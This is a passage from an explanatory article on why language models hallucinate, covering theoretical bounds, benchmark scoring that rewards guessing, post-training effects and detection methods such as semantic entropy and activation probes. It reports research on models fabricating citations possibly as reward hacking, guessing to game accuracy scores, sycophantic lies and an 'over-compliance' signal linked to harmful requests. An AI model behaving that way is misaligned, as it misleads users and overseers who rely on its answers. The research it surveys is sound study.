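- **Valid statements that the model labels errors.** Let B be all the statements at or below the threshold. The valid ones make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model writes statements from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for no more than |V|/|E|. Everything else the model writes from B is an error.

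Adding the two results gives the bound.

Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training sample includes only 80 of them. A model learns those 80 and writes each with a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads the 1% evenly over 365 dates, so it writes a false birthday 19.9% of the time. As a classifier, it accepts the 80 birthdays it has seen and rejects every date for the other 20 people. The true birthdays it rejects make up 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model writes the 80 accepted birthdays as often as the source does, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%.

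A different model could avoid all errors by writing only the 80 birthdays it has seen, each with a probability of 1.25%. This is consistent with the theorem, because δ is then 20% and the bound falls below zero. But pretraining discourages such a model because it rewards a close match to the training source, and a model with a large δ could improve its match just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. δ should therefore be small once training has settled.

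The proof does not depend on the design of the network or on writing one word at a time. OpenAI's preprint points out that people also speak one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody has a list of the facts that a training sample missed. Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share from the sample itself, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the fraction of items in the sample that appear exactly once.

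In the birthday example, a sample of 160 sentences would leave out about 20 of the 100 people. About 32 of the sentences, or 20%, would give a birthday that no other sentence gives. This matches the 20% chance that the next sentence from the source will be about someone new. Someone with only the 160 sentences could estimate that chance by counting the birthdays that appear once, without knowing how many people the source covers.

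Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to "arbitrary facts", which no rule can predict. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of its statements of this kind. The estimate doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule.

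Their model had no prompts and no abstentions. The 2026 theorem adds both. With N training examples, a singleton rate sr and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, it holds with 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result using birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is slightly lower because, with 364 wrong dates and 100 million training examples, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18% minus δ. A companion result shows that some perfectly calibrated model would err at most about 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible.

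The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses the fact that a birthday missing from the training data has no influence on the model. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. No classifier can do better than a coin toss on such a date, so err_iiv on the missing facts is half their total probability. Multiplying by 2 gives the full probability.

Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not solve the problem. In the companion result, the calibrated model gives the correct date for every birthday in its training data. For a birthday it has never seen, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the source and otherwise picks a date at random. It has learned how often people decline to answer, but that rate does not indicate which facts are missing from its own training.

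### How well the bound fits real models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a film's description, such as its director or genre, based on the item before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share could stay below 100% without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose.

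They then fine-tuned small models of the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. To test the calibration term, they kept the singleton rate fixed and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Hallucinations by the smallest T5 model fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

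The experiment supports the general relationship, but not a simple method for applying it. Its models are far smaller than current chatbots, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal. The results also cast doubt on the common practice of removing duplicates from training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

The bound does not explain invented references to books and articles well. These are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few real references should be singletons, because authors, publishers and libraries all list a publication. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that these errors occur instead because the model represents the facts poorly.

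The paper's example of a poor model is an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases, it must choose between "her" and "his" based only on "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it was trained on. A neural network that stores millions of titles in its weights might similarly confuse them, whereas a database would not. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The explanation also shows how little the general theorem rules out, since one can attribute almost any error to a poor model.

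*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (*Profiling Hallucinations* (2026)) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often a model invents a code number for it. But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from the models' training data. A condition can be common in hospitals while its code number is rare on the web, so the result is weak evidence against the bound.

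Frequent facts can also cause errors. In Hu and colleagues' account, a model's expectations depend on how often a name appears in the training text and how often it appears with a given topic. Multiplying the two gives a score for each pairing:

π(name, topic) = π(name) × π(topic | name)

A model can choose a high-scoring pairing even when the question rules it out, such as answering "Einstein" to a description that excludes him. The singleton rate cannot predict this mistake, because both facts may appear thousands of times in the training data.

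Kalai and Vempala also assume that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where known results make some new claims more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making a discovery. The paper adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that have a real chance of being true. If the statements a model draws from this frontier have an average chance γ of being true, the model should make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination at γ = 0.5, and one for every four hallucinations at γ = 0.2.

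They tested this by training models on data with different singleton rates, then asking them for chemical formulas and DNA changes published after the models' knowledge cutoff. More singletons consistently led to more discoveries. In research, then, some of the errors implied by the bound may be worth accepting, provided that someone checks the results.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several authors, including Xu and colleagues (2024), have argued that hallucination is inevitable. One argument is that some problems are too hard to compute. For example, if a user asks for the contents of an encrypted message without supplying the key, no practical program can reliably give the right answer.

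OpenAI's preprint argues that "I don't know" is a valid response to a question a model can't answer correctly. It describes a simple program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. An impossibility proof can show that no program answers every question correctly, but hallucination is inevitable only if the program has to answer or if an abstention counts as a hallucination.

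This is consistent with the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", which refers only to calibrated models. A program that declines to answer anything outside its database matches ordinary text very poorly, so its δ is large. GPT-4 provides some evidence for the trade-off, since the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after further training.

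*Innovation* separates whether a model must hallucinate at all from how often it does. The original bound gives no information once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. More data may not remove the problem, however, because the hallucination rate depends on how much the data still miss. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

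Avoiding errors reduces coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract version of the problem, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown set and must produce other members of it. For any hallucination rate above zero, the paper constructs a case in which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, even if it covers very little of the set. This result applies to algorithms that must keep producing output. A chatbot can decline to answer, but it stops being useful if it declines too often.

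Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the reply about abstention. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, must always produce a continuation. In their view, it follows statistical associations between words and cannot detect when it lacks the facts, so better incentives can change only its style. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that the model gave no false answers when using it.

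The first part of this argument fails because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models do write it. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions in one of Kalai and colleagues' tests. The oracle shows that an outside check can be enough to prevent false answers in the areas its database covers, but not that training could never achieve a similar result. The claim that models have no information about their own ignorance is more serious, but the classifiers described earlier are evidence against it, because they used a model's internal activity to pick out right answers.

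The disagreement is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining alone leads to hallucination, and their proof covers all models, including transformers. The dispute is about whether later training can teach a model when to stop guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and has no information about it. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. In general, if an answer has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so never abstaining gives the highest expected score.

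Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including a set of programming tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades chatbot replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors. An invented answer may therefore still score higher than "I don't know".

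Two of OpenAI's models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The remedy is old: take points away for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q − L(1 − q) on average. This is better than abstaining when

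q > L/(1 + L) = t

With L = 3, the threshold t is 3/4. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. One that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. With no penalty for mistakes, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentive.

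With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini's results would score −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's would score −56.2. This reverses their ranking, although both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Telling the model the rules

Penalties for wrong answers are less effective if the model isn't told about them. A mistake might lose no points or nine, and no single level of caution suits both cases. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rules in the question. The same model can then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

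They tested how this changes the case for a simple method of reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

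| Model | Rules not stated, no penalty | Rules not stated, penalty 1 | Rules stated, no penalty | Rules stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

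The first column is ordinary accuracy. The check lowered it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the questions and right answers from 71% to 61%.

With the rules stated, the check raised every score. Most of this benefit comes from the penalty, since the second column shows that the check also helped when the models were not told about it. The open rubric has a separate effect when there is no penalty, because the method changed in that case. Abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore came from having two tries rather than from abstaining.

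The scores without the check are better evidence for stating the rules. When GPT-5 was told that a mistake would lose a point, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that mistakes carried no penalty, so it had been withholding answers it could have given. GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% when told to make its best guess, overtaking o4-mini at 20.2%.

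With one exception, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions included that threshold.

### Whether scoring is to blame

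The arithmetic shows what a model should do to get a high score, but it does not show that tests made today's models guess. OpenAI acknowledges in its article on the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Tests can influence models only through developers, who choose training methods and decide which models to release.

Kalai and colleagues give no example of a developer who dropped a method because it lowered accuracy. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Their experiment compares the scores of finished models. Nobody trained a model with open rubrics to see whether it hallucinated less in ordinary use.

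Ordinary use is the harder case because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is an advantage of tests that don't state their scoring rules. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a nine-point penalty but still guess when a parent asks about a dose of medicine. The developer would still have to choose how cautious the model should be when a question doesn't specify.

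Wei Xing, in an essay on the OpenAI paper, doubts that developers would choose a high confidence threshold. He argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that checking for uncertainty takes more computing than guessing. The consistency check, for example, runs the model three times for each reply. On this view, changing the tests would help only if customers also came to prefer a chatbot that sometimes answers "I don't know".

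People's preferences also enter training directly, through preference alignment. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models used as judges favor long answers even when they contain errors. A model could therefore learn to guess confidently even if every public test penalized mistakes.

### What later training does

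Research on later training gives a more direct view of cause and effect, because it changes the training and then measures the model.

A 2024 paper by Zorik Gekhman and others, cited in OpenAI's preprint, found that fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Models were slow to learn facts absent from their pretraining data, and the increase came as they learned them. One explanation is that training a model on a question it can't yet answer teaches it both the fact and the habit of answering without knowledge.

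*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate for citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the post-trained models invent many more and the pretrained models invent fewer. These figures are approximate because an automatic judge searched the web for each citation and sometimes failed to confirm real ones.

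These results suggest that the pretraining bound is not the main explanation for invented references. They fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported, since a grader who only counted sources would prefer the post-trained models' answers. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may invent references when told to cite sources they don't have. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not vary the reward.

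In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, so the scoring directly affects what the model learns. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the reward has the same flaw as an ordinary test, because a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. *KARL* (2026) cites earlier studies reporting that standard training of this kind tends to make models more confident, less likely to abstain and more prone to hallucination.

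The habit of guessing may spread beyond the training task. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments in which Yin and colleagues gave models requests that called for a software tool when no suitable tool was available. The models should have declined, but they often made up a tool or used an irrelevant one. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made these errors more common, even when the training used only school mathematics problems. Rewards cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the errors also became more common when a prompt merely switched on a model's reasoning.

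Other teams have changed the reward and obtained the opposite result:

- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gives models a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.
- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, reward abstention when none of a model's sampled attempts at a question is right. Their proxy for hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of the questions.
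- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an all-or-nothing reward based on checking answers against retrieved documents. In biographies, models made fewer claims but nearly as many correct ones.

A model that abstains more might have lost knowledge. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tests this by making the models answer every question. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the models still had the answers and had become more selective about giving them.

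Reinforcement learning can therefore increase guessing or reduce it, depending on what it rewards. This is the best support for the second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, although it concerns rewards in training and not public leaderboards. The developer still has to choose how much to reward abstention. If an abstention earns r points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above r. Raising r reduces false answers but also makes the model withhold more answers that would have been right.

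## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A model trained to abstain will withhold fewer right answers if something in the model separates the facts it can recall from those it can't. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the model's stated confidence, in how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated, and in its internal activity. These signals can disagree. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which suggests it didn't know the date, but it did not abstain.

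### What the model says

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibrated confidence doesn't always help identify wrong answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones.

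Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it whether the answer is true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used a version called P(True) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The model sees several answers it has sampled, followed by its main answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2022, found that models were fairly well calibrated on this task. According to *Consciousness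 with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), they also found that models could tell which questions they were likely to answer correctly.

Open models from 2023 and 2024 did less well. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70 in Farquhar's tests, which covered 30 combinations of model and task. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested it on Mistral 7B and got 0.66 for trivia and 0.48 (no better than chance) for mathematics. The method seemed to work better in larger models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

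P(True) relies on a probability that the user never sees. When models answer in words, they tend to claim to know more than they do. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model leaned toward "yes" even for people and things about which it had answered every test question wrongly. Kalai and colleagues found a similar bias in the frontier models they tested, which guessed too often even when told the penalty for a mistake.

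### How much the answers vary

Variation across samples can help detect invented details without asking the model how confident it is. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) samples several more responses to the same prompt and checks how far they agree with each sentence of the original. The method assumes that facts the model has learned will recur across samples, while invented details will change. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to measure agreement, including word overlap, comparing answers to questions about the text, and asking a language model to compare the passages. In tests on 238 texts by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, asking a language model worked best but took a lot of computing.

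Different words can express the same answer, so counting differences in wording exaggerates a model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much the meaning varies. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The team used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. The team had GPT-3.5 judge this.
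3. Estimate the probability of each meaning and calculate the entropy of those probabilities.

With P(c) for the probability of meaning c and ln for the natural logarithm, the formula is

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The full version estimates P(c) from token probabilities. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it can be used with a chatbot that outputs only text.

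Take the invented question about who designed the lighthouse at Cape Marrow, to which the right answer is Ines Dahl. Suppose ten samples produce these meanings:

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) × ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Stevenson | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Alan Stevenson | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Ines Dahl | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomas Smith | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.17 |

The semantic entropy is 1.17. It would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had meant something different. A program that treated "Robert Stevenson designed it" and "The designer was Robert Stevenson" as different answers could have reached 2.30. To use the score, someone has to choose a cutoff above which the system abstains or looks the answer up.

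The score is calculated for the question as a whole, so it would be 1.17 even if the user received the answer naming Ines Dahl. The program can also group answers wrongly. One model said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, and in other samples that it did so on 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

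Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. For longer text, the team split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much GPT-4's new answers to those questions varied. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

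Neither semantic entropy nor SelfCheckGPT detects an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples name Robert Stevenson, the entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact the model had learned perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues aim their method at "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with the random draw. They say it is not meant for repeated errors, which can come from false statements in the training data. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that no rewording corrects.

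High semantic entropy also doesn't show that the model could have used this information when it gave its first answer. An outside program compares the ten samples, and the model writes each one without seeing the other nine. Farquhar and colleagues write that models know what they don't know but are unaware that they know it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A network's internal activity is available while it writes a single answer. At each layer, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Ferrando and colleagues analyzed these lists in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a large stock of directions d, using only a few at a time:

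x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction is called a feature, *a* is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active on only one group. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on known names of all four types, such as Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on unknown names, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

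To test whether the model uses these features, the team added them to its activations while it answered. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Preventing the network from writing to that feature greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the pretrained model, so later training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed.

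Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced a particular word. When asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", the model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

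Refusal appears to be the default. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. They suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model gave a plausible guess instead of declining. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it couldn't confidently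 name a paper.

The researchers checked this account by changing the strength of particular features:

| Subject of the question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" features strengthened | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" features weakened | It sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Not enough to cause a refusal |
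| Josh Batson | "Known answer" features strengthened | It hallucinates an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" features weakened | It eventually refuses |

The fourth and fifth rows are the best evidence that misplaced familiarity caused the Karpathy error. The result in the third row was unexpected. Most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The evidence comes from a few questions put to one model.

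A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the work beyond English and finds that several languages share features for known names. When prompted in Arabic, Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong answer. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to whether the model has an answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.

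### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in single neurons. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using only a few neurons. In six models, it needed between one and 35 neurons in every 100,000.

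On new trivia questions, these classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Accuracy varied much more between models on questions about nonexistent things. It was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, give up a right answer when the user objected, and carry out harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. The classifiers also worked on the models' pretrained versions, so this activity probably existed before post-training.

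*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions from Google searches. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma closely tracked others that the classifier had left out, and none was selected for all three sets of questions. When many neurons carry the same information, this kind of classifier picks among them more or less arbitrarily, so the selected neurons are better understood as samples of a widespread pattern than as the place where hallucination happens.

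Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's trivia score from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues see the statistically significant change as support for a causal role. The study counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the drop could come from Gemma declining to answer more often, which would fit the idea of over-compliance. With an effect this small, removing a few neurons is unlikely to cure hallucination.

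### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. To build one, researchers have a model answer many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change, and the real test is how well the probe does on questions it was not trained on.

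Orgad and colleagues showed that how well a probe detects errors depends on the token it is applied to. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is stronger at "Hartford", the exact answer, than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral 7B on trivia, a probe on the last token of the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for one on the last token of the whole reply. On mathematics, the figures were 0.92 and 0.74.

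Long answers are harder because they mix true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model wrote it. For training data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers and labeled it supported or not. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The adapted probe also adds a small set of trained weights to the model.

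| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The results on the medical and mathematical questions are encouraging because the probes had no training on either. But in long answers, the adapted probes caught only about 70% of invented details when the team allowed them to flag 10% of the real ones. If 100 out of 1,000 details are invented, such a probe flags 70 of them along with 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms.

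Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Claude's labels agreed with a human checker's in 42 of 50 cases. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

### Probes on new data

A probe can learn the peculiarities of its training questions and fail elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten sets of tasks and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simpler method based only on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Transfer was best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Obeso and colleagues found that probes can also transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on short ones, while probes trained on short answers remained about 0.10 behind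 on long ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. This suggests that a broad signal exists, but that a probe trained on one kind of example may not find it.

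*PARALLAX* (2026) re-ran published detectors with corrected code and found less encouraging results. Five detectors that use the model's internal activity performed close to chance on every collection of texts. Two others averaged about 0.88 across twelve models on one collection, but no method worked on legal texts. Part of the problem is that some probes are trained on text the model only read, and these can give reversed scores when the model writes its own answers.

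### Whether the model knew it was wrong

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* concludes from research on self-knowledge that models have "genuine, measurable access to information about their own states". However, finding a signal of error in a network with a probe is not enough to show that the model knew its answer was wrong.

A probe could score well at predicting errors just by detecting that a question is about someone obscure, since such questions produce more wrong answers. Orgad and colleagues have good evidence that probes detect more than this. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. On some types of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Because all 30 answers were to the same question, the probe could not have used the question's difficulty to choose between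 them.

The probe may still have picked the answer most strongly linked to the question, whether or not it was true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may continue with "Chicago", which it strongly associates with Obama although he was neither born nor raised there. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the error depended on an association with the name.

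Errors based on associations looked much like correct recall internally, and detectors struggled to catch them, though they caught most other errors. Some resemblance was inevitable because the team had used one internal similarity to select these errors, but measurements not used in the selection also showed it. These errors made up only 16% of Llama 3 8B's mistakes. They were more common for famous subjects, which people probably also ask about most.

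The activation at "Hartford" exists only after the model has chosen that word, so a signal there cannot have informed the choice and could at most have prompted a correction later in the reply. A probe at the end of the question, before the answer begins, is a fairer test of what information was available to the model. For Mistral 7B on trivia, this probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a probe at the answer.

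A network can also carry a signal about text it didn't write. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe to check another model's answers, the AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects unsupported statements with a separate model that only reads the text. A reader can notice a suspicious citation without knowing what the writer knew. A probe can therefore succeed without self-knowledge in the model that wrote the answer, though these results don't rule out such self-knowledge.

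Even if a model has an accurate signal of error before it answers, that signal might not affect what it writes. To show that the model uses the signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Adding the unknown-name features causes refusals and removing them prevents refusals, which shows that the model uses them. It is therefore fair to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku could tell it had no paper by Josh Batson to name. In the Karpathy case, the same mechanism signaled that the model had an answer, so there is no reason to think it knew that its answer was wrong.

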